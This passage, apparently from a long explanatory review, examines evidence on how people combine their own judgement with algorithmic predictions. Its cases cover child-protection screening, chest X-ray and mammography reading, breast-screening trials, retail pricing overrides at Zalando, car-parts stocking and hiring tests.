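The researchers suggest that the score saved the teams some of the work of piecing together a family's history, so they could spend more effort on whether the current allegation was part of a pattern or something new. In support of this, harm fell mainly in the more complex cases, such as those with uncertainty expressed in the notes or discussions of at least 15 minutes.

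This evidence is only suggestive, because the changes were small and the researchers chose the words because they fitted their explanation. A team that writes "prior" more often isn't necessarily reasoning better. The researchers also can't rule out that seeing any number would have reminded the teams to consider the family's history.

### Estimating what the algorithm would have done alone

The trial had no group in which the algorithm made the decisions, because the law didn't allow it. Grimon and Mills instead took the children whose scores were hidden, imagined that the county had investigated the 30% with the highest scores, and estimated each child's later harm.

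| Team's actual decision | Algorithm's decision | Estimated harm |
|---|---|---|
| Investigate | Investigate | What actually happened |
| Don't investigate | Don't investigate | What actually happened |
| Investigate | Don't investigate | What actually happened, assuming the child would have been no worse off without the investigation |
| Don't investigate | Investigate | What actually happened, minus an assumed benefit from the investigation |

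The assumption in the third row favours the algorithm, because some of those children probably did need an investigation. For the fourth row, the researchers tried many values for the benefit of an investigation. If it reduced harm by 0.5 standard deviations, for example, a child with a harm index of 2 would have had 1.5 instead. A child with none of the relevant hospital visits couldn't improve, because the index was already at its minimum. More than half of the children in the trial had no hospital visits of any kind after the report, which limits how much the algorithm could gain from choosing different children.

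For benefits of less than 1 standard deviation, which the researchers consider realistic, the teams with the tool did slightly better than this favourable estimate for the algorithm, but the difference was not statistically significant. The trial is therefore reasonable evidence that teams do better with the score than without it, but only weak evidence that they do better than the algorithm would alone. The paper's abstract makes the stronger claim that people and the algorithm together would outperform automation.

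The estimate also applies only to this algorithm and this rule. An algorithm that used the current allegation, or predicted who would benefit from an investigation, might do better. But investigating strictly by score would have broken the law in some cases.

### Race and income

Critics of these tools worry that they will lead to even more investigations of Black and poor families, who are already investigated more often. Fogliato and colleagues compared the share of cases that Allegheny's workers investigated before and after the tool arrived with the share the tool would have selected on its own. The overall rates are higher than in the 2020 analysis, which used a slightly different set of calls.

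| Family | Before the tool | With the tool | Tool alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least one Black child | 68% | 62% | 66% |
| No Black children | 59% | 53% | 51% |
| Poorer neighbourhood | 66% | 58% | 65% |
| Other neighbourhoods | 61% | 57% | 54% |

The racial gap was 9 percentage points both before and after, but would have been 15 points if the tool had decided alone. The gap between neighbourhoods fell from 5 points to 1, and would have been 11 with the tool alone. Neither change over time was statistically significant in the researchers' regressions. The figures for the tool alone are based on the scores that workers saw, including the faulty ones.

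Rittenhouse and colleagues reached a more favourable conclusion with data from 2010 to 2020. They estimate that the Allegheny tool reduced the gap in investigations between Black and White children by 3.3 points, from about 11, and the gap in removals from home by about 1.7 points, or 48%. Their data covered a longer period, and they compared Black children with White children instead of with all others, which may explain the different result. Two of the three authors have helped to develop such tools.

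The Colorado trial is much less informative about race because it included only 170 Black children. The gap in harm between Black children and others shrank by an estimated 62%, but this could easily be chance (p = 0.55). The gap between children in families that received food stamps and other children shrank by 55% (p = 0.17).

The clearest evidence that the tool narrowed a racial gap comes from children with below-median scores. Without the tool, teams were 43 percentage points more likely to investigate the Black children in this group than the other children, according to the regression table, although the paper's text gives 60. With the tool, the gap almost disappeared (p ≈ 0.03 for the change). But some of the groups in this comparison had as few as 23 children. The version of the test that the researchers had planned in advance and a version that added hospital records of race both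 gave smaller reductions that weren't statistically significant.

Grimon and Mills also estimate that the algorithm alone would have investigated more Hispanic and low-income children than the teams did without it. This estimate is more certain than their estimate of harm under the algorithm, because the scores determine whom the algorithm would have investigated, and the estimate doesn't depend on guessing how much an investigation helps. The larger gaps between groups would be easier to justify if the additional investigations had protected those children, but the researchers found no sign that the algorithm alone would have reduced harm to them more than the teams using the tool did.

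## Radiology: doctors who see the patient's history and the algorithm's probability

The child protection teams in Colorado seem to have benefited from a score that left out the current allegation, which the teams already knew about. Radiologists are in a similar position because they can read the patient's history, while many algorithms get only the X-ray. But in an experiment with 227 radiologists, seeing the algorithm's probability didn't make them more accurate on average, even though the algorithm was better than most of them.

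### The experiment

In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (2026, first released in 2023), Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues had the radiologists read chest X-rays from 324 former patients of Stanford's hospitals. For each patient, the radiologists gave the probability of various conditions and said whether they would recommend treatment or follow-up. The main results cover two broad findings, airspace opacity (a pale patch where the lung should be full of air) and an abnormality of the heart or the middle of the chest.

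The algorithm, CheXpert, was trained on 224,316 chest X-rays and used no information about the patient other than the X-ray. The radiologists always saw the X-ray. Depending on the experimental condition, they also saw the algorithm's probability, the clinical history, both or neither. The history included the treating doctor's notes, vital signs and laboratory results. It can change what a patch on the X-ray is likely to be. After pneumonia, the patch is probably pus, but if the patient has no cough, it is more likely to be blood from a cancer.

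Most of the radiologists (159) read 60 patients each, 15 in each of the four conditions. Another 33 read every patient in all four conditions, with at least two weeks between readings of the same patient. The other 35 read 50 patients without the algorithm and then again with it. The last two groups show how a radiologist's estimate for the same patient changes when the algorithm's probability is available.

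Many chest conditions have no definitive test. The researchers asked five experienced chest specialists to judge every case, and counted a condition as present if the average of the specialists' probability estimates was above 50%. Accuracy here therefore means agreement with those specialists, who could all be wrong about the same patient. The main results held under several other ways of deciding which conditions were present.

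### What each kind of information did

The algorithm had an AUROC of 0.85, which was higher than the AUROCs of 78% of the radiologists. A formula that combined a radiologist's estimate with the algorithm's reached 0.88, so the radiologists' estimates contained information that was missing from the algorithm's.

On average, a radiologist's probability differed from the specialists' verdict (counted as 0% or 100%) by 22 percentage points. Seeing the patient's history reduced this gap by 4%, or slightly less than one point. Part of this small improvement may have occurred only because the specialists had read the same history.

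Seeing the algorithm's probability didn't significantly change the average gap, whether or not the radiologists also had the patient's history. Their estimates moved 18% closer to the algorithm's, so they hadn't ignored it. They also took about 4% longer when they could see it.

The average hides gains and losses that roughly cancelled out.

| Algorithm's probability that the condition is present | Effect of showing it to the radiologist |
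|---|---|
| Below 20% | Closer to the specialists' verdict |
| 20–60% | Further from the verdict, with more wrong decisions |
| 60–80% | Slightly closer, but possibly by chance |
| Above 80% | Too few patients to tell |

So seeing the probability made radiologists more accurate when the algorithm was confident that a condition was absent, and less accurate when the algorithm was uncertain. It also helped radiologists who had been unsure themselves, but made those who had been confident that a condition was absent less accurate.

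About 48% of the radiologists did better with the algorithm than without it. Neither experience nor accuracy without the algorithm reliably predicted who would benefit. Agarwal and colleagues cite a 2026 analysis by Daniel Martin that found larger gains among radiologists whose beliefs about their own accuracy were better calibrated. This makes sense, because a doctor who knows how often she is wrong can better judge when to defer to the algorithm.

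### Counting the same shadow twice

Someone who used the probability correctly could not do worse with it than without it on average, because she could always ignore it. The radiologists seem to have given the probability too little weight. They also seem to have treated it as independent of what they had already seen in the X-ray, a mistake known as correlation neglect.

*A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of how much independence between a doctor and an algorithm matters. One person in 1,000 has a disease. The doctor and the algorithm each flag 70% of the people who have it and 1% of those who don't. A single flag raises the chance of disease to only 6.5%, because healthy people are so much more common. If the doctor relies on a bedside examination and the algorithm on laboratory tests, their errors may be independent,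 in which case two flags raise the chance to 83%.

Suppose instead that both rely on the same shadow in the same X-ray and always flag the same patients. The second flag adds nothing, and the chance remains 6.5%. A doctor who takes it as a second opinion will put the chance at 83%, because she has counted the shadow twice. The police officer in Reno made a similar mistake when he counted the likeness between two photographs as support for a face match.

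To measure both mistakes, Agarwal and colleagues fitted a version of Bayes' rule with adjustable weights:

new odds = (radiologist's own odds)^d × (likelihood ratio of the algorithm's probability)^b

With correct reasoning, d and b are both 1, and the likelihood ratio includes only what the algorithm adds to the radiologist's own reading. The best-fitting model had d = 0.88 and b = 0.26, with a likelihood ratio that did not account for the overlap between the algorithm's information and the radiologist's. At b = 0.26, evidence that should multiply the odds by 10 multiplies them by only about 1.8.

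The two mistakes together can explain why uncertain predictions did harm. Suppose 10% of patients have a condition. A radiologist notices a faint patch and puts the chance at 50%, or odds of 1. The algorithm gives 30%. Because this is above the 10% base rate, it is evidence for the condition, with a likelihood ratio of (3/7) / (1/9), or about 3.9. But the radiologist has already taken the patch into account, and 30% is lower than her own estimate. Suppose 40% of patients with this combination of estimates have the condition. The table also shows what happens if the algorithm gives 2%, assuming the correct probability is then 10%.

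| Algorithm's probability | Right answer (assumed) | Radiologist who treats it as independent and gives it full weight | Radiologist with the weights found in the study |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 40% | 79% | 59% |
| 2% | 10% | 16% | 39% |

In the first row, she should lower her estimate from 50% but raises it to 59%. Giving the algorithm too little weight limits her error here, since full weight would have raised her estimate to 79%. In the second row, she moves her estimate in the right direction but not nearly far enough. She does better than she would have without the algorithm, but worse than if she had accepted its 2%.

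The radiologists' readings fit this explanation. In about 23% of them, treating the prediction as independent would push the estimate the wrong way, and seeing the prediction widened the gap between the radiologists' estimates and the specialists' verdict by 4.2 points. In 25%, it would push the estimate the right way without overshooting, and the gap shrank by 9.5 points. In the other 52%, it would push the estimate the right way but too far, and the gap grew by 3.2 points. The weighted average of these changes is an increase of about 0.2 points, which is why the average gap barely changed.

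The researchers didn't preregister this model, and it assumes that a radiologist's stated probabilities capture everything in the X-ray that both she and the algorithm used. The evidence that radiologists misused the prediction is stronger than the evidence for these two particular mistakes, because it comes directly from the randomised comparison.

### When a prediction makes decisions worse

Amin and colleagues work out when a person who double-counts would be better off without the algorithm. In their model, the person estimates a quantity, such as the size of a tumour, from equally informative clues. The algorithm reports a single estimate based on its own set of clues. The overlap is the share of the algorithm's clues that the person already has.

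Let T be the total of the doctor's clues, the algorithm's clues and her prior knowledge, measured as the number of clues it is worth. If she treats the algorithm's estimate as independent, her average squared error is

1/T + 2 × (number of shared clues) / T²

The first term is the error she would have if no clues were shared. The second is the penalty for the overlap.

Suppose the doctor's prior knowledge is worth 12 clues and she has 12 more of her own, so her error without help is 1/24. Suppose also that she already has two thirds of the algorithm's clues. The table shows the errors multiplied by 1,000.

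| Algorithm's clues | Already known to the doctor | Doctor alone | Algorithm alone | Doctor who double-counts | Doctor who allows for the overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 41.7 | 66.7 | 42.5 | 41.0 |
| 12 | 8 | 41.7 | 41.7 | 40.1 | 37.9 |
| 18 | 12 | 41.7 | 33.3 | 37.4 | 33.3 |

The double-counting doctor performs slightly worse with the weakest algorithm, even though its estimate contains new information. When the algorithm is as good as she is, the pair does better than either alone. The strongest algorithm also helps her, but it would do better without her.

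If the overlap is below one half, even a weak algorithm helps. Above one half, it helps only if

algorithm's clues > (prior knowledge + doctor's clues) × (2 × overlap − 1)

In the example, the algorithm needs more than 24 × 1/3, or 8, clues. If the overlap were more than three quarters, either the doctor alone or the algorithm alone would always do better than a doctor who double-counts.

These thresholds don't apply directly to the X-ray experiment, because the model concerns a quantity instead of a yes-or-no diagnosis. It also assumes that the doctor gives the algorithm full weight, while the radiologists gave it about a quarter. But the model shows why a hospital can't tell from a high benchmark score whether an algorithm will help its doctors. Amin and colleagues suggest training algorithms to predict what doctors miss, which would reduce the overlap.

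### Dividing the cases

Agarwal and colleagues conclude that hospitals should usually give a case to either the doctor or the algorithm, and seldom to a doctor who can see the algorithm's probability. When the algorithm gave a probability below 20%, it was more accurate alone than radiologists who could see its prediction. When it was uncertain, radiologists were more accurate than the algorithm, but seeing its prediction reduced their accuracy. A hospital could therefore let the algorithm decide when it is confident and abstain otherwise, leaving the X-ray to a radiologist. Unlike in the usual form of abstention, the radiologist wouldn't see the algorithm's probability.

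How many X-rays the doctors should read depends on the cost of mistakes. The researchers choose the option with the lowest value of

(cost of a missed condition × expected mistakes) + cost of the radiologist's time

They set the cost of a reading at $10 and, based on the radiologists' own decisions, count a false alarm as half a miss. Suppose radiologists would prevent five misses in a group of 100 patients. Their readings would cost $1,000, or $200 for each miss prevented, so the hospital should pay for them if a miss costs more than $200.

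For airspace opacity, the algorithm should decide almost every case if a miss costs less than $100. No matter how much a miss costs, radiologists should be involved in at most about 51% of cases, mostly without the algorithm's help. The division of cases that produces the fewest mistakes also saves about $4.90 per patient compared with having radiologists read everything unaided. If radiologists combined the information correctly, the best policy at $10,000 per miss would instead be for the algorithm to decide 21% of cases alone and for radiologists who see its probability to decide the rest.

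One reason for caution is that the calculation considers one condition at a time, while a radiologist looks for many. An X-ray that the algorithm clears for opacity may still show a broken rib. Radiologists may also read cases differently if they know they receive only the difficult ones, where the algorithm was uncertain.

Another problem is that the algorithm's score determines which X-rays a doctor sees but doesn't reflect the patient's history. If the history contains a decisive fact but the X-ray looks normal, nobody might read the two together. The estimates include any such patients among the 324, but we can't learn much about rare ones from a sample of that size.

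It may also be possible to design better advice. McLaughlin and Spiess (2024), in *Designing Algorithmic Recommendations to Achieve Human–AI Complementarity*, gave people 25 hypothetical hiring decisions and varied the algorithm that advised them. The best algorithm was designed on the assumption that people follow advice only when they are unsure. People who used it did better than both people without advice and the best algorithm alone. This fits the finding that the X-ray algorithm helped radiologists who were unsure, but nobody in the X-ray experiment tried giving the probability only to those radiologists.

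### Deliberately wrong suggestions

The radiologists in the X-ray experiment gave a real algorithm too little weight. Two mammogram studies show that readers can also rely too much on a suggestion.

Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, tested 27 inexperienced, moderately experienced and very experienced radiologists. The radiologists assessed 50 mammograms using BI-RADS, a standard scale for how suspicious a mammogram looks. They also saw a suggested category from what they believed was an AI system. Some suggestions were deliberately wrong, but the radiologists could examine the same image and correct the mistake. According to Diagnostic Imaging's *What a New Study Reveals About AI, Bias and Mammography Assessment*, wrong suggestions significantly reduced the share of correct assessments at every level of experience.

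AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* describes another study, on missed cancers, in which the median reader found 71% of cancers, but only 39% when the AI wrongly suggested that there was nothing to find. Eye tracking showed that readers looked at the cancers less often and for less time after such a suggestion. This points to a different problem from double counting, because a radiologist who barely looks at part of an image has little evidence of her own to weigh against the algorithm. Finding those 39% required corrective overrides, and the readers could have made many more.

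These studies measure the harm when the system is wrong, but not whether using it does more harm than good overall. Suppose the algorithm misses one cancer in ten, and a reader's detection rate falls by 32 points on those cancers. Her overall rate falls by 3.2 points, which a gain of about 3.6 points on the other nine tenths would offset. Whether she gains that much depends on how often the algorithm is right in practice, which a test with planted errors can't measure.

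The two sets of results also conflict less than they seem to, because a radiologist can give a good algorithm too little weight on average and still make some serious mistakes by following it. The tasks differed too, since the radiologists reading chest X-rays saw a probability and those in the first mammogram study saw a category. According to the Radiological Society of North America (RSNA), Dratsch suggests guarding against automation bias by displaying the probability of each output, explaining how the system reasons and making users feel accountable. The X-ray experiment suggests that displaying a probability isn't enough, because doctors can misuse that too.

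### The breast-screening trials

Trials in real screening programmes have had better results. The largest completed trial, MASAI, randomly assigned 105,934 Swedish women to AI-supported screening or to the usual reading by two radiologists. The software sent mammograms with a low or intermediate risk score to one radiologist and those with a high score to two. It also helped the radiologists detect cancers.

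The final results appear in Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026), *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*. Interval cancers are those that screening missed and doctors diagnosed before the next round or within two years. Sensitivity is the share of all cancers that screening found, and specificity is the share of women without cancer it correctly cleared. The detection rates in the table come from *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, an expert panel's position paper.

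| | With AI | Two radiologists without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Interval cancers, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The AI-supported programme also reduced the reading workload by 44%. The difference in sensitivity is unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.031). The difference in interval cancers could easily be due to chance, but the result is enough to show that the programme was not much worse on this measure, which was the trial's main aim.

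Screening with AI found about 1.4 more cancers per 1,000 women, but there were only about 0.2 fewer interval cancers per 1,000. Most of the additional cancers therefore probably would not have appeared within two years. Some may never have caused harm, but the expert panel considers a benefit more likely because most of the additional cancers were small and invasive and had not spread to the lymph nodes.

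MASAI provides good evidence for this way of organising screening but little evidence about overrides. The two groups differed in how many radiologists read each mammogram and in what those radiologists saw, so the trial can't separate the two effects. No group had the algorithm decide alone, and the published totals don't show how often radiologists dismissed its marks or how often they were right to. The same improvement could result from many good overrides or from very few overrides of a good algorithm.

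The MASAI trial doesn't refute Agarwal and colleagues either. Their experiment compared one radiologist with and without the algorithm's probability, whereas MASAI compared a whole programme with the usual pair of readers. Part of the programme's success may come from using the second reader's time on the riskiest mammograms.

Another approach keeps the radiologist's judgement independent. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* describes a Swedish study, ScreenTrustCAD, in which the algorithm acted as a third reader and the two radiologists didn't see its output. If the algorithm's score was above a set level, the mammogram went to a consensus meeting even if both radiologists had cleared it. The radiologists couldn't double-count the algorithm's opinion in their first reading, but they could at the meeting.

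The most recent trial, ScreenTrustMRI, reported its main results on 30 November 2026. It included 1,315 women whose mammograms radiologists had cleared but whose AI risk scores were in the top 6.9% according to *AI-based selection of individuals for supplemental MRI in population-based breast cancer screening*. The trial compared an additional MRI scan with no MRI. Hall (2026), in *Can AI Risk Prediction Optimize the Use of Supplemental MRI*, reported that over 27 months the rate of interval cancers, invasive cancers larger than 15 mm and cancers that had reached the lymph nodes was 4.8 per 1,000 women with MRI and 26.1 without.

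This strongly supports offering MRI to such women. A high score meant that a woman was at high risk, not that her mammogram showed cancer, so a radiologist could clear the mammogram without contradicting the score. The trial therefore didn't test overrides. Because all the women in it had high scores, it tested the benefit of MRI for them, not whether the algorithm chooses women better than another method would.

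These results may not hold for other systems and countries. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*, a review of studies up to 2025, found that only one randomised trial, with one system in one country, had shown an increase in cancer detection. In the studies it pooled, algorithms had an average AUROC of about 0.89, but the expected range in a new setting was 0.73 to 0.96. When researchers ran Google's system at 12 British screening sites without letting it affect care, they found a distribution shift and had to recalibrate its threshold, according to *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*.

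To learn whether overrides help, researchers would need to record the algorithm's output and the radiologist's decision for each mammogram, then follow the women long enough to see which cancers appear. England began a trial in November 2026 that will involve nearly 700,000 women over three years, according to CNA's *England launches world's largest AI-aided breast cancer screening trial* (2026). At the rates seen in MASAI, these women would have roughly 5,000 cancers, enough to compare corrective and harmful overrides in detail if the trial records both the algorithm's output and the radiologist's decision.

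## Business decisions: managers who override prices and hiring scores

A company can test its managers' overrides more directly than a hospital or a court can. It can let managers change an algorithm's prices, ignore the changes for a randomly chosen half of the products, and compare the profits. Overrides are frequent, so the samples are large, and the outcome is measured in money instead of by an expert's opinion. The data also don't have a gap like the one in the bail data, because the company sees whether a product sells at whichever price it picks.

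In the two companies that ran such tests, overrides as a whole either lowered profit or had no clear effect on it, but some kinds of override were worth a lot of money.

### Discounts at an online fashion retailer

Zalando, one of Europe's largest online fashion retailers, sets most of its prices by algorithm. *Human-Machine Interactions in Pricing* (Huelden, Jascisens and colleagues, 2024) explains how this works and reports two experiments on about 700,000 products. Three of the four researchers worked for Zalando.

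Each week, one program forecasts demand for every product in every country at 15 discount levels. Another program then picks the discount, from 0% to 70%, with the highest predicted profit for a given revenue target. Safety limits, such as a maximum price change from one week to the next, restrict its choices because the forecasts can be unreliable.

Each category manager looks after one part of the range, such as men's outdoor sportswear, and can see the algorithm's price and propose a bigger discount. Their overrides affected about 7% of daily prices and accounted for 15% of revenue. The managers follow fashion closely and may notice a trend before it shows up in the sales data. But they always propose the same discount in every country, while the algorithm can charge more where demand is stronger.

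The company thought it too risky to start by blocking every override, so the researchers tried to guess which ones were doing harm. They used the company's own forecasts to predict the profit margin at the algorithm's price and at the manager's price, and ranked the overrides by the difference. The first experiment covered only the lowest-ranked half, with 32,897 products in 12 countries. For 15 days, without the managers' knowledge, the company blocked these overrides for a random selection of products and applied them as usual to the rest.

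The second experiment lasted 13 days and covered about 650,000 products in eight countries. This time the company blocked all overrides in the treatment group, regardless of rank. The table shows the effect of blocking on products whose prices managers had tried to change. The 95% intervals are calculated from the published standard errors.

| Overrides the company blocked | Sales | Revenue | Profit | 95% interval for profit |
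|---|---|---|---|---|
| First experiment: lower-ranked half | −65% | −60% | +237% | +178% to +295% |
| Second experiment: all | −39% | −38% | −13% | −29% to +4% |
| Second experiment: lower-ranked half | −27% | −21% | +11% | −9% to +30% |
| Second experiment: higher-ranked half | −50% | −51% | −32% | −54% to −11% |

Profit can more than triple even when sales fall by 65%. Suppose a jacket costs the company €40 to buy and deliver. At a manager's price of €42, the company sells 100 jackets and makes €200. At the algorithm's price of €56, it sells only 35 but makes €560. The percentage increase in profit is so large because the company was making very little on these products with the overrides in place, and was even losing money on some of them.

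In the second experiment, blocking every override had no clear effect on profit overall, because the effect differed between two groups. Blocking the higher-ranked overrides cut profit on those products by about a third, so these managers had improved on the algorithm. Blocking the lower-ranked ones seemed to raise profit, but the gain was far smaller than in the first experiment and could easily be due to chance. The two gains are percentages of different baselines, so they aren't directly comparable, but the harm from bad overrides looks less certain than it would from the 237% alone.

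The evidence for the ranking itself is stronger. Even within the first experiment, where every override was forecast to perform poorly, blocking overrides gained 58% less money on the better-ranked products than on the worse-ranked ones. In the second experiment, the effects on profit differed by 43 percentage points between the two halves. The researchers didn't report a test of that difference, but if the two estimates are independent, it is nearly three times its standard error.

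### How a forecast can identify a good override

Huelden and colleagues think safety limits explain why a manager can propose a price that is better than the algorithm's according to the company's own forecasts. Suppose a 30-point rise in a discount is forecast to be the most profitable, but the limit is 10 points a week, so the algorithm raises it by only 10. A manager who knows that the trend is over may propose 30, which matches the forecast. Neither the forecast nor the manager's judgment would be enough to justify such a big change alone, but their agreement makes it safer.

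The researchers didn't test this explanation, but they found some evidence for their account of the bad overrides. Prices varied more between countries once the company stopped applying the managers' uniform discounts.

Two weeks is also a short time to judge a discount. Managers often cut a price to avoid being left with unsold stock, and the benefit of clearing it may not appear until the end of the season. Revenue fell sharply in all four comparisons, so a company that valued sales over profit might have welcomed even some of the lower-ranked overrides.

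Zalando has since changed how people take part in pricing during its sales events. Birr, Huelden and colleagues (2026), in *High-Frequency Pricing at Scale for E-Commerce*, describe a system that chooses the discount with the highest value of

long-term profit + α × revenue during the event

Long-term profit includes what the company could earn by keeping the product and selling it later. Staff choose α after seeing the predicted results for several values. If α is 0.2, for example, the system will give up to 20 cents of long-term profit for another euro of revenue now. People still set the company's goals and can intervene in a crisis, but the algorithm calculates most individual prices.

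In 23 tests across 12 markets, this system earned about 6% more profit than the earlier mixture of algorithms, manual analysis and rules of thumb, with about the same sales and revenue. The new system also made forecasts daily instead of weekly, so it's unclear from these tests how much of the gain came from reducing the managers' role.

### Car parts with no sales history

George Mason University's *In an Algorithmic Workplace, How Can Humans Excel?* (2021) describes a longer experiment that Saravanan Kesavan and Tarun Kushwaha (2020) ran at an American car parts retailer. The retailer had a tool that used local car registrations, the weather and each product's sales history to flag poorly selling products for removal from a store's shelves. The company's buyers rejected more than half of the tool's recommendations and kept the products.

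For 12 months, the company followed the buyers' overrides in randomly chosen stores and ignored them in the others. The trial covered more than 30,000 products. The stores where it followed the overrides were 5.77% less profitable.

But the overrides raised profitability by more than 23% for products that were new to the market. They lowered it for products with stable or declining sales, which made up the vast majority. While a new car is under warranty, its owner usually gets parts from the dealership, so the retailer has few sales to predict demand from. The buyers know people at the manufacturers that supply the dealers and can ask them which parts are selling. This explanation comes from interviews with the buyers, not from the experiment, but it fits the pattern well.

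The retailer could have kept the gains and avoided the losses with a simple rule that allowed overrides only for new products. Suppose new products bring in 10% of its profit. A gain of 23% on them adds 2.3% to the total. For the overall result to be a loss of 5.77%, the overrides must have cost about 9% on everything else. Under the rule, total profit would rise by 2.3%. Unlike Zalando's ranking, the rule doesn't require a forecast for each override. The company only needs to know that the tool has little data on products of that kind.

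In a later experiment at an American chain of car parts shops, people could adjust the inputs to the forecast instead of overriding the final decision. Profit rose by 4.92% on average, according to *Introduction to the Special Issue on the Human-Algorithm Connection*, which summarises 39 papers on people and algorithms. The gains were again larger for products with less historical data, and also for those with high margins or large suppliers.

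### Hiring against the test

Hiring provides less direct evidence, because nobody sees how a rejected applicant would have done the job. Hoffman, Kahn and Li (2015), in *Discretion in Hiring*, studied 15 companies that hired people for simple service jobs, similar to data entry or call centre work. Half of the new workers left within about 99 days, and the first few weeks were often paid training, so the companies cared a great deal about how long a new worker would stay.

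The firms introduced an online test of skills, personality and fit for the job, which rated applicants green, yellow or red. Managers saw the colour but could hire anyone they liked. After that, new workers stayed about 25% longer, so the colours contained useful information.

The researchers count one exception for each pair of applicants in which the manager hires the one with the worse colour and not the one with the better colour. The exception rate is this count divided by the largest number of exceptions the manager could have made. Suppose three green and two yellow applicants compete for two jobs, and the manager hires one of each. Two greens go unhired while a yellow is hired, which makes two exceptions. Hiring both yellows would have made six, so the exception rate is one third. The average rate was 22%.

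Managers who made more exceptions hired people who left sooner. Workers stayed 6% to 7% less time for each additional standard deviation in their manager's exception rate. This held when the researchers compared managers at the same location who had similar groups of applicants. Locations with more exceptions also gained less from the test.

The managers might have made exceptions to hire fast workers rather than loyal ones. The researchers had data on output per hour for about a quarter of the hires, and they found no sign that exceptions improved it.

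Managers were not randomly assigned to make exceptions, so other explanations are possible. For example, the data didn't include who had received a job offer. If all the green applicants turned a job down, a manager who then hired a yellow one would appear to have made an exception. The result was similar in cases with at least as many green applicants as jobs, where this error is less likely.

The link between exceptions and short stays also doesn't show that most exceptions were mistakes. A manager who makes few exceptions may choose them well. To examine individual choices, the researchers looked at applicants whom a manager had passed over but hired in a later month. Greens who had been passed over for a red applicant stayed 14% longer than that red hire, and yellows stayed 12% longer. Greens who had been passed over for a yellow stayed only 4% longer, a difference that could be due to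 chance. The evidence against hiring reds is stronger than the evidence against hiring yellows. In both cases, though, managers may have picked the best of the applicants they had passed over.

The better and weaker bail judges overrode their algorithm about equally often, so a high override rate isn't always a reliable sign of poor judgement. But these hiring managers seem to have been overconfident. In an online experiment by Dargnies and colleagues, also summarised in the *Introduction to the Special Issue on the Human-Algorithm Connection*, telling managers how well they had hired raised the share who let an algorithm decide from 34% to 50%.

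People can be overconfident in their own judgment without disliking algorithms. Glaeser, Hillis and colleagues, in *Decision Authority and the Returns to Algorithms*, studied a city department that inspects restaurants. Two algorithms picked restaurants with over 50% more violations than the inspectors' own choices. Even so, the inspectors were only half as likely to visit a restaurant an algorithm had recommended as one they had ranked highly themselves. The department hadn't told them that the recommendations came from an algorithm. The researchers found little sign that the inspectors were saving travel time or pursuing more serious violations instead.

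### Averaging when one should add

A buyer who has a tip from a supplier knows something the algorithm doesn't, and should be able to improve on its forecast. Balakrishnan, Ferreira and Tong (2025), in *Human-Algorithm Collaboration with Private Information*, argue that people often waste this advantage. They settle on a forecast between their own and the algorithm's, giving their own about the same weight whether or not they know anything extra. The researchers call this naive advice weighting.

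Suppose an algorithm predicts that a shop will sell 100 units of each of two products. The algorithm uses the sales data perfectly, while the shop's buyer always overestimates by 20 units when she works from the same data. She knows nothing extra about one product, but a supplier has told her about an order that will add 60 units to sales of the other. The table shows what happens if she averages her forecasts with the algorithm's.

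| | Algorithm | Buyer's own forecast | Average of the two | Algorithm plus her extra information | Actual sales |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No extra information | 100 | 120 | 110 | 100 | 100 |
| Supplier's tip | 100 | 180 | 140 | 160 | 160 |

She moves the forecast for the ordinary product by 10 units when she should have left it alone, and the forecast for the other product by 40 when she should have moved it by 60. She adjusts the algorithm's forecast too much when she has nothing to add, and not enough when she does.

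No fixed weight suits both products, because the best weight on her own forecast is 0 for the first and 0.75 for the second. If she has a tip for one product in ten, a weight of 0.48 gives the lowest average squared error. Giving the two forecasts equal weight is therefore close to the best fixed choice, but she is still wrong by about 10 units on ordinary products and 22 on those she has a tip for.

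In an online experiment, Balakrishnan and colleagues asked people to predict the demand for 20 products with an algorithm's help. They tended to give the algorithm's prediction a constant weight, which increased their prediction error by 20% to 61%.

In another experiment, telling people which inputs the algorithm used reduced the error by 25%. They didn't need to know how it worked. If the buyer learns that the algorithm uses past sales but not suppliers' tips, she can see that a tip adds information but her own reading of the sales data doesn't. Radiologists who double-count an X-ray also need to know which part of the algorithm's evidence they already have. In a third experiment, the researchers encouraged people to stop averaging and use only their private information to decide how far to depart from the algorithm. This reduced the error by 34%.

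A company can also ask a person how much the algorithm's forecast should change because of what only that person knows, instead of asking for a full forecast. *Eliciting Human Judgment for Prediction Algorithms* proposes this method and proves, in simplified models, that it gives more accurate predictions when people's judgements contain random errors. In the example, the buyer would answer "0" and "60" instead of "120" and "180", so her mistakes with the sales data couldn't affect the result.

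### Detectors that state a confidence

None of these managers saw a numerical estimate of how likely the algorithm's output was to be right. The hiring test came closest, but its colours ranked the applicants without indicating how likely each ranking was to be right. The results therefore can't show whether a well-calibrated confidence score would have led to better overrides.

In a fact-checking study by Agarwal and Moehring (2025), people could see how confident the AI was. They changed their minds too little when it was confident, mainly because they overestimated their own accuracy rather than because they distrusted the AI. The best policy was to let the AI decide when it was confident and to give people the uncertain cases along with its prediction. Showing people the predictions added almost nothing to the benefit of dividing up the cases. The hiring managers and inspectors also put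 too much faith in their own judgement, so seeing a confidence score might not have changed their behaviour much.

Simply averaging two estimates could do as much harm with probabilities as with sales forecasts. Suppose a smoke camera raises an alert with a calibrated confidence of 95%. An employee looks at the same picture, sees nothing the software hasn't used, and puts the chance of fire at 45%. Averaging the two gives her 70%, but she should have stayed at 95%. She then goes to the room and finds only a steaming kettle, which is 1,000 times as likely if the alarm is false. This lowers the odds of a fire from 19 to 0.019, a probability of about 2%. If her own estimate is now 1% and she averages it with the camera's 95%, she gets 48%. If a missed fire is ten times as bad as a wasted trip, she should dismiss the alert when the chance of fire is below about 9%, so averaging would lead her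 to call the fire crew when she shouldn't.

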